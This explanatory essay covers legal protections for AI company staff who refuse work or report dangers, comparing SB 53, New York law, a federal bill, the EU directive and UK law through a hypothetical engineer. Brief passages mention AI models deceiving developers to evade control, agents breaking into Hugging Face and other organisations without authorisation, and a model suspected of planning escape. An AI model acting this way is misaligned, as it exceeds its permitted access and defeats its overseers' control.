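Many researchers may be willing to stop work if their colleagues do, but not alone. Under a proposed conditional pledge, each signatory would promise to leave capabilities work (work that makes models more powerful) for a set number of months if enough researchers across the leading companies promise the same. The pledge would ideally cover Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

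The first step would be an anonymous survey of which terms researchers would accept. A website would then show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. If the pledge needed 500 signatures to take effect and only 499 people signed, nobody would have to stop. Once the pledge took effect, signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

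The pledge keeps staff from risking their jobs for a protest that too few people join. Because many people must agree before it takes effect, it also largely avoids the unilateralist's curse, provided they don't all make the same mistake. Even if the pledge never took effect, governments could learn from it how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the work down.

Getting 500 signatories to stop work is harder than collecting their signatures. Turner's worry about retention bonuses applies here too, since a company that saw the total approaching the trigger would have time to offer them. Anonymity protects signatories from retaliation, but it also lets them break their promise without anyone noticing. Some would risk more than their pay, because a foreign researcher on an American H-1B visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Organisers would also have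 to check that signatories worked at these companies, and every method of verifying a work email address carries some risk.

Researchers might also stop work and find that it made little difference. If the companies that didn't take part were only a few months behind, they could catch up during a long pause. So far the pledge is only a proposal.

### When does a refusal change anything?

Refusal stops a task only if everyone who could do it refuses, whereas a leak takes only one willing person. Suppose that *n* people could each do the task, and each would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others. The probability that they all refuse is *r*^*n*. If *r* is 80 per cent and only three people understand the system, that probability is 51 per cent. With ten people it falls to 11 per cent, and with 50 it is practically zero.

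Organising helps because it makes the decisions less independent. If the ten people decided as a group, with the same 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the work would rise from 11 to 80 per cent. This may be why a handful of engineers delayed the air gap while hundreds of signatories didn't stop the Pentagon deal. The engineers withheld work that Google needed, whereas the signatories asked Google not to sell something it had already built.

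Staff disagree about how replaceable they are. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018, but DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that their skills were scarce and that the company worried about losing people. Both accounts could be true, since a company can lay off thousands of ordinary engineers and still struggle to replace a specialist in training large models.

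AI agents weaken refusals more than hiring more people would. An agent that can do the task and never refuses is an extra worker whose *r* is zero, so the chance of stopping the work falls to zero however many people refuse. Some models decline harmful requests, but the company that trains a model can usually change that or use a different model. The DeepMind organisers want a union now partly because they expect companies to claim soon that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

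Staff will probably keep some leverage where the company needs a person's judgement, reputation or signature. A senior scientist's resignation can still damage a project, and an evaluator who won't approve a safety report can at least force a manager to find someone who will. But an engineer can't expect to prevent much by refusing a task that an AI agent could finish the same day. The engineer might still refuse so as not to be complicit, but reporting what the task is for would probably do more to prevent the harm.

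## What must an employee believe to be protected when reporting in the United States?

An American employee who reports a danger must show a reasonable belief that it was real, but seldom has to prove that it was. The employee must also show that the relevant statute covers that kind of danger. AI staff are more likely to fail to show coverage than reasonable belief.

Suppose Dana, the engineer with the badly run test, is considering three reports to a government agency:

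- Her company published a promise to let outside experts test every new model for help with biological weapons, then released one without the test.
- She puts the chance that another model will help somebody start an epidemic, killing 1,000 people, at 2 per cent.
- A medical feature sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. She thinks it will probably injure about ten people seriously before anyone fixes it.

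As far as she knows, no law forbids the company to release the second model or the medical feature.

### What makes a belief reasonable

Courts usually split reasonable belief into an objective part and a subjective part, which is that the employee really holds the belief. Grace Pierce, the doctor who refused to work on the saccharin formula, would have had trouble showing this, because she testified that she didn't know whether the saccharin was unsafe. Employees can avoid this problem by reporting exactly what they believe. Dana believes there is a 2 per cent risk, so a report that the model *will* cause an epidemic would greatly overstate that belief.

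The belief must also be objectively reasonable, meaning that someone else could have reached the same conclusion. For federal employees, judges ask whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably agree, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. A belief can therefore pass even if many experts reject it. In corporate fraud cases, courts compare the employee with a reasonable person who has the same training and experience. This helps an evaluator who notices a danger that a layperson would miss, but it also makes an elementary statistical mistake harder to excuse.

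Facts an employee could easily have found matter a lot at an AI company. If the testers put the results of a second, better test in a shared folder and Dana never opens the folder, her belief that nobody tested the model properly looks much less reasonable. If the company refuses to show her the results, she can fairly judge from the evidence she has.

### Substantial and specific danger

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, not employees of AI companies, but state lawmakers have borrowed its language. The Act protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". New York and Illinois use the same phrase, and SB 53, California's AI law, uses it with the adjectives reversed. State courts don't have to follow federal rulings on what the phrase means, but they will probably consider them.

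The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, who lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court told judges to decide whether a danger is specific by considering how likely the harm is and when it may happen, and whether it is substantial by considering how bad the harm would be. A danger that could hurt people only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify, and a harm expected soon counts for more than one in the distant future. Chambers eventually won and got her job back in 2011.

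Dana's dosage errors pass this test easily. They are likely, they will happen soon, and a wrong dose can kill.

The epidemic is a harder case. A 2 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths means 20 deaths on average, which is worse than ten injuries. But a court following *Chambers* would consider likelihood and consequences separately rather than multiply them, so an enormous harm doesn't necessarily make up for a small chance. The courts also have no fixed percentage below which a danger becomes speculative.

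Dana can help herself by showing how she reached 2 per cent, because a judge can do very little with a number based only on her intuition. Perhaps she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a capable group will try to misuse the model, and a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards will fail if one does. Multiplying the two gives 2 per cent. She can support the first figure with past attempts and the second with test results, and a judge can examine both.

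Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But the judges who developed it mostly dealt with familiar dangers, such as badly policed roads, and nobody knows how courts would treat a danger with no precedent.

Federal employees like Chambers can also keep their protection when they talk to a newspaper, as long as no law makes the information secret. Dana lacks this advantage because the statutes that might protect AI staff cover reports to managers and officials, not to the press.

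### Lawful dangers in California and New York

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This matters at AI companies because managers have often read the same test results as the employee who reports them.

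Section 1102.5 doesn't protect reports of dangers that are legal. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, provides extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company legally releases the model anyway, it can fire the safety tester who tells the government.

New York's Labor Law 740 would protect the tester, because it covers reports of dangerous but legal practices and refusals to take part in them. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore be protected when making a report that a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for making.

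The New York law also requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer about the problem before going to a public body, so that the employer has a chance to fix it. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

New York also has the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and whose main duties begin in 2027. The act doesn't seem to have its own whistleblower section, but Section 740 already protects people who report violations of any law, so each duty in the act adds to what New York staff can report with legal protection.

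### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 fills part of the gap in California law. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).

The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. Other companies have probably joined them since.

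Only a "covered employee" can rely on SB 53 to report a lawful danger. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition: an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in injury, death or loss of property;
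- actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Dana tests whether models help with pathogens, so she almost certainly meets the definition. It is much less clear who else does. LawAI observes that everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of theft, so a court that reads the definition broadly could include a large share of a company's staff, while a narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. An engineer who improves a model's coding ability and notices something alarming by accident may not be covered.

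Employees are better protected when they report illegality. Section 1102.5 still protects all employees, and SB 53 created new legal duties whose violation they can report. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before SB 53, an employee who knew that a company had misdescribed its safety work might not have been able to identify a law the company had broken.

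### Which dangers are large enough

To be protected under SB 53 when reporting a danger that breaks no law, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must also be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk", the requirement that limits the protection most.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a model contributes materially, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also cause the harm in one of the listed ways:

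- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers only certain kinds of large-scale harm, but the harm doesn't have to be likely, as long as the risk is "foreseeable and material". A 2 per cent chance of an epidemic could well qualify, while a model that is certain to kill 49 people doesn't. LawAI also criticises the single-incident rule, because a model could kill hundreds of people one at a time without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition.

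Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose model helps outsiders carry out cyberattacks. This case falls outside the definition because the expected damage is too small and a criminal would be directing the attacks. Someone who had foreseen the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have had a slightly stronger case for protection, since evading a developer's control is on the list. But a break-in at one company's servers probably would not have seemed likely to cause a billion dollars in damage.

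SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Because of the second exclusion, SB 53 doesn't cover a Google engineer's report of a belief that the Pentagon's lawful use of Gemini will kill many civilians.

### Where the report can go

Under SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, covered employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include a friend on the safety team who has no authority to investigate, a journalist, or the kind of independent expert body that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may not include members of Congress. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly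 protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In principle, a middle manager can therefore no longer keep a concern from reaching the board.

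The channel may not keep employees anonymous in practice. If a company has only a few dozen covered employees, and only four of them saw a particular test, it can probably guess who wrote a report about that test. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter.

LawAI also criticizes the external channels for guaranteeing neither anonymity nor confidentiality, which seems a little too pessimistic. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered employees may use the state's whistleblower hotline, and the Attorney General must keep callers' identities confidential during the first review of a call. The bill also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

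A bigger weakness is that Dana's report of a 2 per cent risk could lead to nothing, even if she keeps her job. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change course. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly anonymised figures on reports from covered employees, which should at least show whether anyone is using the system.

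### If the company retaliates anyway

SB 53 lets an employee who wins a retaliation case recover lawyers' fees as well as damages, and it eases the burden of proving retaliation. Perhaps more usefully, a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case is going on. To get that order, the employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Being back at work during a two-year lawsuit could be worth more than the damages at the end to someone whose shares vest every few months.

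California's fines for breaking the whistleblower rules are too small to deter large developers. The Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A large developer has annual revenue of at least $500 million, so each $10,000 fine is at most 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

The law also forbids contracts that would prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so an employee who signed a broad confidentiality agreement can still go to the Attorney General. However, federal immunity from trade-secret liability applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. Someone reporting a danger that breaks no law would be wise to leave out technical secrets the official doesn't need.

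### How the law shrank

SB 53 covered more people for most of its passage. An earlier draft included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI called "close to ideal". The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excused a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

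Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that these late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Excluding contractors probably did the most damage, because outside testers may see a danger first. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few would want to risk their income on that.

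But "illusion" is too strong. The earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law halved it. The draft restricted company policies that silence staff but didn't mention individual contracts. LawAI criticised that omission, and the final law restricts those too. Since January 2026, any employee of a large developer, including a recruiter, has been able to report a breach of the company's safety framework and claim protection.

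### Was a narrow test the right choice?

The strongest reason for a narrow test is that a law protecting every disclosure would leave AI companies' legitimate secrets open to rivals. LawAI adds that public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them. Limiting protection to staff whose job is to assess catastrophic risks also has some merit, because their reports will generally be better informed than those of other staff.

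These are good arguments for controlling who receives a report, but they don't justify a minimum of 50 victims. The Attorney General can keep a report secret as easily when ten people are in danger as when ten thousand are. A designated office with secure procedures, which LawAI recommends, would protect companies better than a high casualty threshold does. Limiting reports to covered employees makes some sense, but an uninformed colleague would still need reasonable cause, which already excludes most bad reports.

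A more serious worry is that a broad law could bring officials more reports than they can handle. They might miss a report about pathogens among ordinary product complaints from thousands of staff. But New York has protected reports of smaller dangers in every industry since 2022, so there is precedent for a lower threshold.

California's working group on frontier AI, whose report shaped SB 53, seemed close to recommending in its draft that staff be able to report lawful risks only if the company had broken its own policies. In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because every promise would give staff something to report. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees, but everyone else still has fewer violations to report if the company writes a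 vague framework.

### Good faith or reasonable cause?

SB 53 uses two standards of belief. A covered employee may use the anonymous internal channel if they have a good-faith belief, which only has to be honest. The ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for the belief. LawAI points out that an employee can therefore honestly report a danger through the proper channel, lose their anonymity, get fired, and then learn that they have no claim under this section because a court finds the belief unreasonable.

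Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the OpenAI staff behind the 2024 letter, favours protecting anyone who reports in good faith. Some existing laws already use this standard. Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that protects employees with a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger, and a federal railway statute that protects workers who report a hazardous condition "in good faith". The argument for a good-faith standard is that AI staff can't know in advance what a judge will find reasonable, particularly where experts disagree and the company controls most of the evidence, so cautious people will keep quiet even when a court would have protected them.

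The argument for requiring reasonable cause is that a good-faith test protects sincere reports even when they have little basis. Suppose one strange conversation with a model convinces an engineer that it is secretly planning to escape. Under a good-faith test, the company can't discipline him for reporting this to the Attorney General every week. A reasonable-cause test would probably allow the company to discipline him, while still protecting a colleague who ran a careful experiment and misread the result.

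A "good faith" requirement can also lead an employer to attack the employee's motives, for example by producing messages about a missed promotion, even though someone who hates their manager may be right about the pathogen test. Under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, by contrast, an employee's motive doesn't disqualify a report.

The best standard of belief probably depends on who receives the report. A mistaken internal report wastes an hour or two of the company's time, so honest belief should be enough, and California could fix the problem by forbidding retaliation against anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith. A state investigation burdens everyone more, which justifies requiring reasonable cause. But the standard of belief matters less than the standard of harm. Dana has excellent evidence of the dosage errors and would meet either standard of belief, but SB 53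 doesn't protect her because her case involves ten people and the law's threshold is 51.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would remove the minimum number of victims. It was introduced on 15 May 2025 in the Senate as S. 1792 and in the House as H.R. 3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, in every state, who report either of two things.

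One problem the bill covers is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security failure that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The bill sets no minimum for the damage, so an engineer who reports a badly protected server needs to show less than one who reports a danger to the public.

The other is an "AI violation", which covers any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers any "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety.

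The whistleblower must reasonably believe that the conduct is one of these. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the bill as requiring only good faith, but the U.S. Congress text uses the stricter "reasonably believes" standard, as does the House version on Congress.wiki. Reports may go to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem. As in California, the list doesn't include the press.

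An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill allows years to file the lawsuit, with an absolute limit of ten years after the violation. But its complaint procedure comes from an aviation law that gives workers only 90 days to complain, so it would be unwise to wait.

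An employee who won their case would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration first.

### What the bill's supporters want to change

In July 2026 researchers from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, who support the bill, published a list of proposed amendments to it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which appear in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to address both the danger and the company's response to it, and an employer could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

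They overstate the burden slightly, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But if the phrase is read literally, the bill might not protect an employee's first warning, which is the one a sensible law would most encourage. Suppose Dana discovers a danger on Monday and tells her manager on Tuesday. The company has not yet failed to respond, because it didn't know about the danger. Deleting the phrase would solve this problem.

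Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. At present, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 gets no federal protection unless the same conduct breaks a federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed. They would extend the bill to outside evaluators who test a company's models under an agreement, and add protection for some refusals.

Their proposal on equity could matter most to staff. The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half of that pay is equity and a court counts only salary, double back pay for a year out of work comes to about $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer lost. If the court also counts the shares, it comes to about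 $1.1 million.

The proposals would fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, and protect foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs. They would also protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, but never disclosure of classified information. Gitau and colleagues call this protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, although federal employees such as Chambers already have some protection when they talk to the press. It is the most contestable of the proposals, because a frustrated employee can easily believe that official channels would be futile.

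### Where the bill stands, and whether Congress could weaken state law

According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the bill was referred to that committee.

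That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In September, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators were still debating a broader bill on AI companies' safety precautions. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but thought the process might be slow. It is safest for anyone considering a report in December 2026 to assume that the federal protections are not in force unless a lawyer confirms that they are.

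Congress could also take protection away through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

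How much protection staff would lose under a federal ban on state AI laws depends on its wording. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 cover employers in every industry, so the ban probably wouldn't affect them. SB 53's whistleblower clauses apply only to frontier developers and would be much more vulnerable. Staff would also lose protection indirectly if Congress overrode the duty to follow a published safety framework. Breaking the framework would no longer be illegal in California, so section 1102.5 would no longer protect staff who reported it, even though the section itself hadn't changed.

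### Dana's three reports

The table assumes that Dana is a covered employee of a large developer, works in the relevant state, has reasonable grounds for each belief, and reports to an agency that the law permits.

| Law | Missing outside test | 2% risk of an epidemic | Dosage errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes, if the promise is in the company's framework | No | Only if she reasonably believes they break a law |
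| SB 53's whistleblower clauses | Yes, on the same condition | Quite possibly | No |
| New York section 740 | Probably | Uncertain | Very probably |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Uncertain | Probably, if the company has not responded properly |

The missing test is the easiest of the three to prove, because Dana can compare the promise with the release date. Her protection still depends on where the company made the promise. Breaking a promise in the framework is a violation, but if the promise was only in a blog post, she has to argue that the post was false or misleading. The company may not have lied if it meant the promise in March and abandoned it in June. It could also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

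SB 53 is her best option for protection in California if she reports the epidemic risk. She should describe how the model would help, what the safeguards failed to stop and roughly how many people could die. If she mentions only "serious misuse", her report may not show a catastrophic risk.

The dosage errors are the most probable of the three harms, but California's AI law does not cover them. Dana would have to look for another law that the feature might break, such as the rules on medical devices or on misleading consumers. If she reasonably believes the feature breaks one, section 1102.5 protects her even if she is wrong. If she finds nothing, she can rely only on the judge-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, which might not protect her.

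## What tests do the European Union and the United Kingdom apply?

Unlike California's SB 53, neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom sets a minimum number of victims. In the EU, Dana has to connect a danger to a breach of EU law. In the UK, she can report a danger that breaks no law, but the danger must be "likely".

### Reporting to the company or an authority in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. States may offer more protection, so the details vary by country. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, former employees and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place.

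The directive protects whistleblowers who had "reasonable grounds to believe", when they reported, that their information was true and that the directive covered it. Under the preamble, whistleblowers keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, and their motives are irrelevant. Reasonable suspicions are enough without positive evidence, but the directive doesn't protect people who pass on "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay".

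The main limit is that the report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection or privacy. A breach can include conduct that is formally legal but defeats the purpose of a rule. If the breach hasn't happened yet, it must be "very likely to occur". That phrase applies to the breach, not the harm, so a report about a small chance of a disaster can still qualify if the breach itself is very likely.

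Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. Under the directive, governments must encourage staff to use this channel first where it would work and they don't fear retaliation. But Dana may go straight to a public authority, and she needs no stronger evidence to do so than she would to report internally.

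Under the EU's whistleblower directive, if an engineer reports a breach and then suffers a detriment at work, the court presumes that her employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove otherwise. She isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can remove these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully silence her about a breach. The directive doesn't protect an engineer who only refuses a task, because it defines retaliation as a response to a report or disclosure.

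### When may EU staff go public?

Article 15 protects people who tell the public in any of these situations:

1. They have reported to an authority, with or without telling their employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline, which is three months, or up to six for an authority with good reason.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The article's examples are an emergency and "a risk of irreversible damage".
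3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably not get the breach fixed, for instance because somebody might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

A whistleblower who goes public needs a further reason for not leaving the matter to the authorities, but does not need stronger evidence that the breach is real.

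The directive doesn't define "manifest". If the word means obvious to any reasonable person without further inquiry, article 15 resembles the black-flag rule for soldiers but is much looser. The judges in the Kafr Qasim case required the illegality to be certain, while a whistleblower under article 15 needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a breach *may* be a manifest danger. And because article 15 covers danger that is "imminent *or* manifest", an obvious danger that is years away could qualify.

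The example of irreversible damage loosens the test further, because a risk of irreversible damage need not be obvious. The preamble to the European Union's law lists such a risk as a separate ground for going public, and includes harm to a person's "physical integrity". A court that followed the preamble could protect someone who disclosed an uncertain but deadly danger. A stricter court could hold that the preamble isn't binding and that the article itself requires an imminent or manifest danger. A lawyer would probably advise an engineer to plan for the stricter court.

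American reformers disagree about copying this part of the directive. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave. They don't recommend this protection for the United States because it would be unprecedented there. But the amendments that AIWI and its partner proposed for the federal bill that same month include it.

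### How the AI Act widens the directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that this July's amendments left the article unchanged. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on the same day.

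The act requires companies that build the most capable models to examine how dangerous those models are and make them safer (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This gives safety staff something to report before anyone is hurt. An engineer who finds that the company skipped a serious risk assessment can report the omission without having to show that the model is dangerous.

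Much remains outside the act:

- Most rules for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.
- The act excludes AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little to Google staff who object to Pentagon work.
- It excludes AI that exists solely for scientific research.
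- It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The exclusion for testing may matter most, since safety staff often see a danger before release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the AI Office has demanded information from both companies. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion means the act does not cover such incidents, but this is disputed.

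That argument matters more to the companies than to their employees. To be protected, an employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the law covers what they report, and a court could hardly call that belief unreasonable when Commission officials seem to share it. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to act on the report.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can send reports and documents anonymously, in any EU language. They can then answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. In a technical dispute, for example, an official can ask Dana which version of the model the testers used.

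AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all reports and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent to share their identity. AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies but says it can't verify how well they work in practice. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

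Staff in California can use the tool too, but AIWI says the directive protects only people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among its permitted recipients either, so staff in California would rely mainly on anonymity.

The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool. The directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally. This requirement doesn't cover reports to the AI Office, which isn't a national authority.

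### What British law protects

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, workers must disclose information that they reasonably believe "tends to show" one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger (quoted in the Employment Tribunal case *Christopher John v The Ministry of Justice*). The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to the health or safety of "any individual". A danger to one person is therefore enough, even if the employer is breaking no law.

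Blake Morgan's *What is a qualifying disclosure* explains that, since June 2013, workers must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Dana should easily meet this requirement when she reports a danger to the public. The danger does not have to be imminent, although it does under the British rule on leaving dangerous work.

British law adds requirements as a report goes beyond the company and, unlike the EU directive, raises the standard of belief. To tell her employer, Dana needs only the reasonable beliefs above. To tell a regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that her information is "substantially true". To go to the press, she must also act reasonably and not for personal gain, and must normally either have told her employer or a regulator first or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Neither of those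 last two conditions applies if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but going public must still be reasonable.

A dismissed employee also has to persuade the tribunal about the employer's reason, because dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the main reason for it. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the original tribunal had decided that the employer dismissed Bibescu for poor performance, and the appeal judges treated this as a finding of fact.

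### Does "likely" mean more likely than not?

In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled against a consultant who claimed he had lost his contract as punishment for whistleblowing. Kraus, who worked for Penna, had advised a client that it could breach employment law. The tribunal held that "likely" required more than a possibility or a risk, according to Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up*. Kraus's information had to tend to show that a breach was "more probable than not", but he had said only that the client *could* break the law.

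The tribunal in *Kraus* also held that the legal obligation had to exist. In 2007, the Court of Appeal considered the case of Babula, a college lecturer who had reported another lecturer's comments as incitement to racial hatred. A tribunal had decided that he had no protection because the comments were incitement to religious hatred, which wasn't yet a crime. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and held that *Kraus* was wrong on this point, Personnel Today reports. Workers can now still be protected if they make a reasonable mistake about what the law forbids.

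Babula's case was about whether the offence existed, not what "likely" means, so the reading of "likely" as "more probable than not" seems to have survived. That reading isn't very secure, because the House of Lords interpreted "likely" in disability law as "could well happen" in *SCA Packaging v. Boyle* (2009), and a court might one day do the same in whistleblowing law.

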